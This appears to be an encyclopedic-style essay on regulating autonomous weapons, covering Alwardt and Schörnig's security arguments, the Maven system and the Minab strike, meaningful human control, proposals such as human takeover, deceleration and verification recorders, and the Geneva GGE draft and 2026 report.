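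The last step is the loss of control. If each side must keep acting faster, people may lose it without anyone having decided to give it up. Armed forces want to keep control of their own units, which is partly why Alwardt and Schörnig expect this argument to interest them.

Much of this is inference from other fields. The most direct evidence in Sauer's account is a war game by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The players set their systems to full automation to show resolve, and in one case the systems used force when the people had not meant to. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the escalation they describe would not occur against an opponent without such weapons. Sauer mentions a suggestion that AI could reduce false alarms by making nuclear warning systems more reliable. Each step is plausible, but nobody knows how likely the whole sequence is.

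Even so, some opponents of a ban take the security argument more seriously than the other arguments. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) rejects the arguments from principle as based on dubious premises, but accepts that security concerns show a need for regulation.

### Deciding from a machine's picture

Alwardt and Schörnig's concern with speed extends to weapons that people still fire. Commanders increasingly rely on software that sorts huge amounts of data and presents a picture of the situation, sometimes with a recommended action. A person with little time cannot check how the software arrived at that picture, and so may have very little control over a decision that is formally theirs.

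The American Maven system proposes targets and a person approves them, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Schwarz and Renic cite a press report that users could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, an average of 45 seconds each.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

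Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

The explanations in the press point to different failures. Outdated intelligence could have misled even officers working with paper maps. If someone ignored a warning, at least one person had useful information and the organisation failed to act on it. Only the explanation that officers relied too much on AI directly matches Alwardt and Schörnig's concern. To judge how far that reliance contributed, outsiders would need to know what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they had to look at it. Until the Pentagon publishes that information, the Minab strike is consistent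 with Alwardt and Schörnig's argument but cannot confirm it.

Heller's reply to the general worry is that trusting a machine too much does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that people can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right. That is true, but someone with 45 seconds may be unable to tell whether the machine is right.

The case does support Alwardt and Schörnig's complaint that the Geneva talks are too narrow, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven.

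### Doubts about meaningful human control

Supporters of meaningful human control hope it can answer both the legal and the ethical objections. A person who understands the attack can apply the law and take responsibility, and states would no longer have to agree on a definition of autonomy. Alwardt and Schörnig see the attraction but object that states would have to define "meaningful" instead. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

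Ekelhof also examined how a fighter pilot carries out a typical bombing mission. The pilot usually does not confirm the target by eye, and other people do much of the finding and tracking. If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to see and understand the target, ordinary air forces already lack it. Alwardt and Schörnig give air combat beyond the horizon as another example. They also fear that governments will either reject the concept as too demanding or accept it and make it meaningless.

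Sauer replies that no single standard fits every weapon. A frigate's defensive system can remain under human control while it selects targets and fires by itself, provided that it attacks only incoming missiles, runs in this mode briefly and operates on an uncluttered sea. For a tank gun in a city, he wants a person who understands the situation to trigger every shot.

A text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law responds to the example of the pilot by treating human control as the whole set of structures through which people manage a war. On this view, the pilot does not need to see the target if others have examined it properly and the pilot can rely on their work.

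These replies defend the concept against Ekelhof's example, but they make it harder to write into a treaty. Someone has to decide how much control each situation requires, and spreading control across an organisation makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has checked. Alwardt and Schörnig doubt that an abstract principle will be enough unless states can verify that others are following it. They would rather start with rules that slow military action down.

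### Whether security arguments have moved the leading powers

Alwardt and Schörnig hoped that security arguments would persuade governments unmoved by legal and ethical ones. There is little sign that they have, since the United States and Russia were still resisting a treaty in November 2026.

Supporters of regulation have taken up the security argument. The ICRC now warns of risks to global security as well as to civilians. In *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the campaign group Article 36 asks states with military interests in these weapons to compare the security benefits of regulating them with those of leaving them unregulated.

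The powers themselves have moved most clearly on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not cover conventional weapons.

The Geneva talks have not properly examined the security argument, because their mandate still centres on humanitarian law. But ignorance of the danger was probably not the main obstacle, since Sauer saw signs in 2021 that both the United States and China understood it. Chinese writers had a term, "battlefield singularity", for combat that moves too fast for people to follow.

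A government that fears a faster rival may want to sign a treaty or to build the faster weapon first. It has good reason to choose the treaty only if it can check that the rival is complying, but Alwardt and Schörnig concede that nobody has yet found a way to verify what a weapon's software does.

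## Alwardt's proposals for rules that keep humans in control

Since nobody can yet check what a weapon's software does, most of Alwardt's proposals concern how armed forces use a weapon. In *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), the chapter he wrote alone for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), he proposes a way to test scenarios, a rule that a person must take over before a lethal attack, and worldwide limits on use. In their 2021 article, he and Schörnig also argue for slowing warfare down and name some uses that states could allow or prohibit. Alwardt calls the ideas in his chapter "more or less realistic" and points out several of their weaknesses.

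### Testing scenarios of use

Alwardt thinks it hopeless to look for definitions of "autonomy" and "human control" that fit every unmanned weapon. He suggests that negotiators describe situations in which armed forces might use a weapon and judge each by four factors:

- **The weapon's abilities**, which depend on its hardware, its software and the infrastructure that supports it.
- **The mission**, including its objective.
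- **The surroundings**, which could be a battlefield or a busy city.
- **The level of human control** over steering the weapon, assessing the situation, choosing targets and firing.

Three of these factors resemble the scales he devised with Krüger, and the mission is a new factor. Negotiators would look for combinations of factors that cause legal, ethical or security problems, and then write rules to prevent them.

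Alwardt's example is a weapon with simple sensors and little computing power that has to find and kill enemies in a city, with nobody steering or watching it. He only asks whether this is a problem, but it fairly clearly is, because the weapon could hardly tell a fighter from a resident and nobody would be there to notice a mistake. It is less obvious which factor to change. A rule could keep such weapons out of cities, limit them to targets like armoured vehicles, or require a person to choose each target. Better sensors might also help, but other governments would find it hard to check the sensors' quality.

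The test also gives a plausible result for a ship's missile-defence gun, though Alwardt does not apply it to that case. In automatic mode, humans have little control over the gun, but the other factors make up for this because its sensors suit its one narrow task and there are few civilians on the open sea. If the ship sails into a strait below an airline route, the surroundings change, and a rule might require the crew to approve each burst.

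Alwardt says that negotiators should weigh the test's factors against one another but does not explain how, and he concedes that the approach needs detailed work and has to be practicable. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether to allow it. Negotiators would also apply the test to one weapon at a time, whereas the escalation that worries Alwardt and Schörnig arises when fast weapons on both sides react to each other. To account for this, negotiators would have to count the opponent's weapons as part of the mission or the surroundings.

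### Human takeover

For lethal attacks, Alwardt's chapter offers a stricter idea, which he compares to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Programmers would build the protection of human life into the weapon, so that it could not select targets by itself or kill people. To carry out a lethal attack, an operator would have to override this programming, take full control, assess the situation, choose the target and fire.

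Alwardt writes that most earlier proposals gave the operator only a veto. The difference between a veto and the takeover rule matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose a drone has picked out a man on a roof and the operator is distracted for ten seconds. With a veto, the drone fires because nobody stopped it, whereas under the takeover rule the man survives because nobody started an attack. Alwardt adds that an operator who does attack is directly responsible for the death. But that operator may still rely on software to describe the situation, so taking over the controls does not guarantee an independent judgment.

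Alwardt concedes that such programming would be difficult to make permanently secure and verifiable, and that there is no trusted way to do it. The idea will therefore remain "science fiction for the time being".

Jamming is a further objection to the takeover rule, since an operator can take over a weapon only while the link to it works. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the ability to operate without a signal as one advantage of autonomous weapons. Under the takeover rule, a drone that lost contact could not kill anyone. That is safe, but commanders would have a strong reason to remove the rule if the enemy could make their drones harmless by jamming them.

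The war in Ukraine supports this objection only in part. When a drone finishes an attack after losing its link, the pilot has usually picked the target already. This comes close to satisfying the takeover rule, although nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. By 2025 both armies were also flying drones controlled through an optical fibre, so these had no radio link to jam. Armies can therefore cope with some jamming without letting a machine select targets.

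A drone that looks for a new target after losing contact would clearly break the rule. Altmann writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from early models that fighters may have used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023.

### Deceleration

Alwardt and Schörnig want arms control to begin by slowing military decisions and actions, and they expect human control to follow as a welcome consequence. States could agree to set speed limits for certain military actions, build pauses into urgent procedures, and refrain from acting on untested analyses that come only from a computer. Alwardt and Schörnig think such a treaty may be easier to agree on than an abstract principle, because armed forces automate largely under pressure to be fast.

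They compare this with taking nuclear weapons off alert. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, it cannot launch them until crews have put them together. In a crisis, that delay gives its leaders time to find out whether a warning is false.

Another reason Alwardt and Schörnig start with speed is that drugs or implants might one day help soldiers think and act faster. Such soldiers could satisfy a demand for human control and still make a crisis more dangerous, but a speed limit would apply to them too.

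The nuclear comparison is weakest on cheating. Mounting a warhead takes time even when a government is frightened, and other states may be able to see it happening, but a drone's owner can secretly delete a pause from its software. If two navies agree that their drones will wait 60 seconds before firing and one cuts the wait to 5, its drones can fire for 55 seconds while the other side's are still waiting. Altmann points out that the fear of being cheated can lead even honest states to keep forbidden weapons in secret.

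Slowing a weapon down also does not guarantee human control, since a machine can wait a minute and then fire by itself. A treaty would have to specify what a person must do during the pause.

Not every weapon can wait for a person to decide. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggested that systems that shoot down missiles and shells should hold their fire for as long as a person could still decide, and fire automatically only when waiting longer would be unsafe. They would allow this exception only under human supervision and never against people. Because the rule delays firing for as long as the situation permits, negotiators would not need to agree on a number of seconds.

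### Limits on use

In his own chapter, Alwardt treats deceleration as one possible result of "rules of engagement" that would apply to unmanned weapons worldwide. He distinguishes limits on where armed forces use these weapons, what operations they use them for and what the weapons can do. States might restrict their use in cities, for example, or reserve certain analyses and decisions for people. The advantage is that negotiators would not have to decide whether a cargo drone is a civilian aircraft or a weapon, because the rules would apply to how armed forces use it.

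The article with Schörnig proposes more specific rules. They would allow autonomous weapons to defend a perimeter within a clearly defined battlefield, or to fight other uncrewed systems in the air. They would prohibit using these weapons in cities and other highly dynamic surroundings, in situations where they could destabilise a crisis, and for the targeted killing of people.

These are only examples, and they leave gaps. An unmanned submarine that hunts crewed submarines is on neither list, although Alwardt and Schörnig mention it elsewhere as a use with little risk of breaking humanitarian law. The lists also don't make clear whether a weapon defending a perimeter may fire at soldiers who approach on foot. "Targeted killing" usually means a planned attack on a chosen individual, which a sentry gun does not carry out. If Alwardt and Schörnig want to keep machines from choosing any human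 target, they need a broader prohibition.

Combat between uncrewed aircraft is attractive as a permitted use because it puts no crew at risk. But Altmann and Sauer use two drone swarms reacting to each other as their example of how a war could start by accident. Alwardt and Schörnig could reply that their rules prohibit uses that destabilise a crisis, so the swarms could fight during a war but not patrol a tense border beforehand. The two governments would then have to agree on when a crisis had begun.

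In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) propose similar limits out of concern for civilians. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, they would limit its targets, its tasks and the time and area in which it operates. They would also let people supervise it and step in where necessary, and would control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out for the duration of an operation. That last measure is a useful addition to Alwardt's limits because civilians may enter a battlefield that was empty earlier in the day.

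### Verification

Counting weapons, the traditional method of arms control, fails when drones differ only in their software. In the JAPCC chapter, Alwardt adds that the hardware can also mislead inspectors. The owner can sometimes remove a weapon before an inspection and put it back afterwards. A high payload used to suggest a military purpose, but many civilian drones now carry heavy loads. He expects that some systems will be identifiable with certainty as military only by their use.

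More thorough inspections would also be difficult. States keep the inner workings of their weapons secret and are unlikely to let inspectors examine them, and checking large numbers of drones in detail would take too long. States could demonstrate what their weapons can do, but they could easily hide some abilities. Altmann notes that even if inspectors read the software and found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version after they left.

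Alwardt suggests some partial remedies. States could disclose information voluntarily while they look for something better. They could also track exports of key components, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for missile parts, and restrict sales to any buyer who collects a suspicious combination. Export tracking might reveal that someone is building a weapon, but it could not show whether a person ordered a particular attack.

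For that, Alwardt refers in both of his 2021 texts to a recorder that Gubrud and Altmann designed. It would check attacks afterwards, in five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, which commands it received, and who the responsible operator and commander were. The state keeps this record.
2. A computer condenses the record into a short code called a hash. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, it will no longer produce the same hash. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
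3. A tamper-proof "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. It sends them to a second box on the weapon, which also logs the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the stored codes.
5. If the inspectors doubt that a person ordered an attack, they ask for the original record and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record.

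The recorded times also matter, because an operator's command given at 14:03:07 cannot have caused a drone to fire at 14:03:05. The record could also show how long the operator looked at the target, which would help verify a required pause, but it would not prove that the operator understood what was on the screen.

In Altmann's 2024 version, inspectors request records some months after an attack, when the records no longer reveal anything useful to the enemy. The inspectors could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those in which the reaction seems too fast for a person. The technology is mostly ordinary, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used.

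A state could keep unregistered weapons without a recorder, or blame jamming for a missing code. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating, weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, and automatic defence systems. A check months later can deter only governments that worry about being caught, and it cannot protect a navy whose opponent has secretly shortened the agreed pause. The recorder is also meant to document a human command, which does not exist in the autonomous uses that Alwardt and Schörnig would allow. For these uses, it would have to record where the weapon was and what it attacked. Their description of the recorder mentions telemetric data, which could include this information.

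Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. But those weapons offer much smaller military advantages than autonomous weapons, so a state loses less if a rival cheats.

Better verification might not bring the reluctant powers to a treaty either. Doubts about verification were a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies then published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann himself thinks that a lack of political will is the main problem, and that governments have sometimes used verification as a pretext for opposing arms control.

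### Conditions for arming German drones

In May 2020 Alwardt applied some of these ideas to a decision his own government was facing. Germany had flown unarmed drones in Afghanistan and Mali for years, and the defence ministry was holding an expert hearing on whether to arm them. In IFSH's *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020), a press statement issued on the day of the hearing, he did not oppose armed drones outright. He said Germany should approve them only after meeting several conditions:

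- The government had to specify when and under what operating conditions the armed forces could use the drones.
- It had to establish who would be responsible for their use and how parliament could exercise full oversight.
- It had to respond to the effects on international security, through arms-control initiatives or measures to build confidence between states.
- It had to work out beforehand how to stop the growing automation of armed drones from leading to lethal weapons beyond any human control, and where to draw the line.

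The drones were remotely piloted, so the last condition concerned systems that might follow them. Alwardt feared that arming the drones would set a precedent. He also warned that the military advantages would not last, because other countries would acquire such weapons and Germany would have to face them.

Parliamentary committees approved missiles for Germany's leased Heron TP drones in April 2022. Alwardt had wanted a limit on automation first, but that limit has still not been settled, and the German government now wants more latitude.

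### The Geneva draft and the Red Cross position

Part of this approach had reached the UN talks by 18 December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's draft of that date, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American preference for "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". Like Alwardt's scenario test, the draft makes the necessary control depend on the situation but gives no method for working out how much is enough.

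Alwardt's practical measures are similar to his limits on use. He proposes that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. They should also be able to deactivate it in time or have it disable itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. These limits would stop a weapon from operating outside the scenario for which its users approved it.

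However, "should" is weaker than "must", and the draft's firm prohibitions mostly cover weapons and attacks that humanitarian law already forbids. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also called on delegates to restore a deleted passage that required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

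The report the GGE adopted in September 2026 is weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down, and Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, concludes that it defines the weapons but weakens control over them. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

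Its definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the earlier wording required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Different sensors and computers in a military network may contribute to each attack, so the new wording may make it impossible to say in advance what belongs to the weapon. This fits Alwardt's view that a weapon's capability comes from the interaction of its parts. It also means inspectors might not know which parts to inspect.

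The ICRC wants a binding instrument with stricter limits on targets. In August 2026 it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a house that soldiers are using. The first rule would settle the question about the sentry gun that Alwardt and Schörnig leave open. But because it bans only targeting people "directly", it could still permit an attack on a crewed tank, whereas Alwardt and Schörnig would allow air combat only against uncrewed systems.

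The largest differences concern security. The December draft has no speed limits, no rule for weapons that could destabilise a crisis, and no international verification. Each state would investigate its own possible violations, so a government would have to rely on a rival it distrusted to investigate itself. States would exchange information about their legal reviews only voluntarily.
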